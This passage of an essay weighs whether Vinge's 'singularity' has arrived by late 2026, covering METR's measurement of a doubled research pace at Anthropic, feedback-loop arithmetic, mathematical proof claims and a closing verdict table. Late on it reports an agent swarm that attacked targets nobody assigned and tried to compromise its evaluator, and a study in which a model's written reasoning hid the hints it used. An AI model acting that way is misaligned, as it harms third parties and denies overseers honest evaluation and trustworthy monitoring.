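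A doubled pace is compatible with very different futures. Take a year's worth of progress at the old pace as the unit. A company working at twice that pace finishes the next unit in six months, and what happens afterwards depends on how each unit changes the pace:

| Change in pace after each unit | Time for the next ten units | In the long run |
|---|---|---|
| None; it stays at 2 | 5.0 years | Steady progress |
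| It rises by 0.4 | 2.9 years | Ever faster, but finite at every date |
| It rises by 20 per cent | 2.5 years | Infinite after three years |

The last two rows are identical for the first two units, since 20 per cent of 2 is 0.4. METR's estimate describes the starting point of all three. Telling them apart would require repeated measurements of the pace over several years' worth of progress, with a margin of error much smaller than the gap between 1.3 and 3.

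The doubling could also come from a feedback loop that would die out if people stopped contributing. By the formula 1/(1 − k), a steady loop gain (k) of 0.5 is enough to double the pace, and METR's range of speed-ups, from 1.3 to 3 times, corresponds to gains between 0.23 and 0.67. This calculation doesn't prove that the true gain is below 1, because the formula gives a gain below 1 for any finite speed-up.

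In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues tried to estimate the strength of the feedback loops directly. They drew AI progress as a network of quantities linked by arrows. Each arrow has an elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity rises when the other rises by 1 per cent. Whether progress accelerates depends on the product of the elasticities around each loop.

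Suppose a 10 per cent better model makes research 6 per cent more productive, and that this makes the next model 3 per cent better. The elasticities are 0.6 and 0.5. Their product, 0.3, serves as the loop gain, with the same threshold of 1.

Cunningham and colleagues calculated from existing data that the loops were not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration on their own, though they seemed to be getting stronger. They published what they called a back-of-the-envelope calculation in September, before METR had finished its work at Anthropic. Cunningham also works at METR. The two results don't conflict, because his concerns whether the loop could keep accelerating by itself, while METR's concerns how fast Anthropic was progressing.

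They also distinguished narrow from broad capabilities. An AI might become much better at tests of AI research, and so raise its score on an index, without becoming better at other economically valuable work. Chalmers said the argument needs a link between the ability that grows and the abilities people care about, and in this case that link would be weak.

The writer Ramez Naam raised a related doubt in his September 2026 essay *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?*. He interpreted OpenAI's results as showing that its models had stayed roughly level on its real research tasks while their scores on other tests rose. If so, better models were not yet much better at research, and the feedback from capability to research would be weak. METR later found that Anthropic did speed up, which counts against a general version of this claim. But METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, and Naam's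 doubt is strongest for research that nobody can specify well in advance.

Another reason for caution is that the loop still includes people. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting them, and less through work it does alone. McCandlish summarised METR's view as that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself. This resembles Engelbart's laboratory, with much better tools, more than Good's machine that designs machines. METR did see signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger part.

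*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) separates three quantities that a better measurement would need to distinguish: how much a better AI raises the productivity of research, how quickly further improvement gets harder, and how long an improvement takes to result in better research. Part of the potential gain can also be lost, for example if engineers can't test or deploy an idea. METR's doubling time combines all of these into one number.

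METR found no clear sign that a shortage of computing power, data or ideas would stop progress within 12 months. However, it had changed its mind about these obstacles several times as it received more information, and it was not confident in its conclusion. Anthropic removed the detailed analysis, which would have been the best public evidence on how much harder each improvement is getting.

In September 2026 more than 20 researchers, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, published a joint paper on when people might leave the loop. They wrote that some tentative extrapolations suggest AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028. Their concern is the feedback loop, but the date comes from extending a trend. It is an estimate of when AI might take over such projects, not of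 whether the gain would then exceed 1.

Anthropic has also begun experimenting with the delay. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) quotes its promise to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving future models. Häggström, who wants development to stop altogether, found the offer absurdly small. If six more generations separated today's models from dangerous ones, the waiting periods would add up to 12 weeks.

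His criticism is fair about the date, because a minimum delay rules out infinite growth at a finite date. But each round could still bring a very large improvement, and the previous model can continue the research while the new one is delayed.

### Mathematics, surprises and reasoning that people can't read

A doubled pace would matter little under Vinge's definition if people could still foresee what the models will do. The most impressive candidates for superhuman thought in 2026 came from mathematics. In the November week that Bauschard describes, an Anthropic mathematician working with Claude claimed a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Anthropic and OpenAI also posted rival proofs, five hours apart, of a 47-year-old conjecture in the theory of computation.

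These remain claims until other mathematicians check them. If they are all correct, Claude will have helped to do something that the best mathematicians had failed to do for more than 160 years, which would be strong evidence of superhuman ability in at least part of mathematics. But Vinge's later definition requires minds that surpass people "in every intellectual and creative dimension", and according to METR, the same company's models still needed people for the most important steps in their own training.

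A proof is also a poor example of a thought beyond human understanding. Checking a proof usually takes less ability than finding it, and software can check every step even if no one has the patience to read it. Most mathematicians already believe the Riemann hypothesis, so a proof would confirm what they expect, using steps they had not foreseen. In the same way, people can expect the stronger chess player to win without being able to predict the moves.

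A proof whose central idea nobody could explain after years of study would be closer to what Vinge had in mind, but it would not be conclusive. In 1976 mathematicians proved the four-colour theorem with a computer that checked far more cases than anyone could by hand, and nobody concluded that the computer was more intelligent than humans.

Forecasters did misjudge the year. thezvi notes that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times, much lower than METR's central estimate. But they understood the quantity they were forecasting and were wrong only about its size. Vinge's definition is met only when people no longer know which quantities to forecast.

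A stranger accident that summer was Amodei's second reason for slowing down. A swarm of OpenAI's agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, attacked the AI company Hugging Face. As Singh reports Amodei's account, the agents attacked targets that nobody had told them to attack and tried to compromise the system that was evaluating them. OpenAI had not foreseen this, but people could understand it afterwards, since a dishonest student might also interfere with an examiner. In that respect the incident was closer to an ordinary fall in the stock market than to the unpredictability Vinge described.

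The incident fits one of the signs that Vinge listed in 1998, when he guessed that animal terms might come to describe the most powerful systems best. "Swarm" is now the usual word for a large group of agents. But he meant this only as a sign that the singularity was approaching, and his predicted window for the singularity itself runs until 2030.

Developers try to catch such behaviour early by reading the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. This works only if the text reflects what the model is doing. In an experiment that Anthropic published in 2025, researchers put hints into test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, the hint appeared in its written reasoning only about a quarter of the time. If developers lose this source of information, or can't trust it, they will be worse at predicting what their systems do next.

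That would be a serious problem for safety, but it isn't evidence of a superhuman mind. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning was already an unreliable record of how it reached its answers, though the model was well below the best human experts at most things. Engineers also couldn't tell why much simpler neural networks made their decisions. A superhuman system could in principle explain itself very clearly. Weaker monitoring therefore makes the future harder to foresee, but under Vinge's definition the unpredictability has to come from superhuman intelligence.

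### The verdicts

Each definition has a demanding version and a milder one, and they give different results for the end of 2026:

| Definition | Condition | Evidence | Has it happened? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trend, 2005 version | A year's new computers have a billion times the capacity of all human brains | Test scores and task lengths have risen faster since 2024, but the calculation uses neither | No |
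| Trend, 2024 version | People merge with AI and expand their minds millions-fold | Better AI models, which people still use as separate tools | No |
| Unpredictability, strong version | Minds beyond human understanding | Claimed proofs that mathematicians can check, and accidents that people could explain | No |
| Unpredictability, comparative version | Greater minds make the future less predictable than earlier inventions did | Forecasters underestimated the pace, but nobody has measured the loss of predictability | Not shown |
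| Feedback loop, core claim | Intelligence improves the means of producing intelligence | AI probably accounts for most of a rough doubling in Anthropic's pace | Yes, with people still in the loop |
| Feedback loop, strong claim | The gain stays above 1 up to superintelligence | Cunningham and colleagues judge the loops too weak so far, but strengthening | Not shown |
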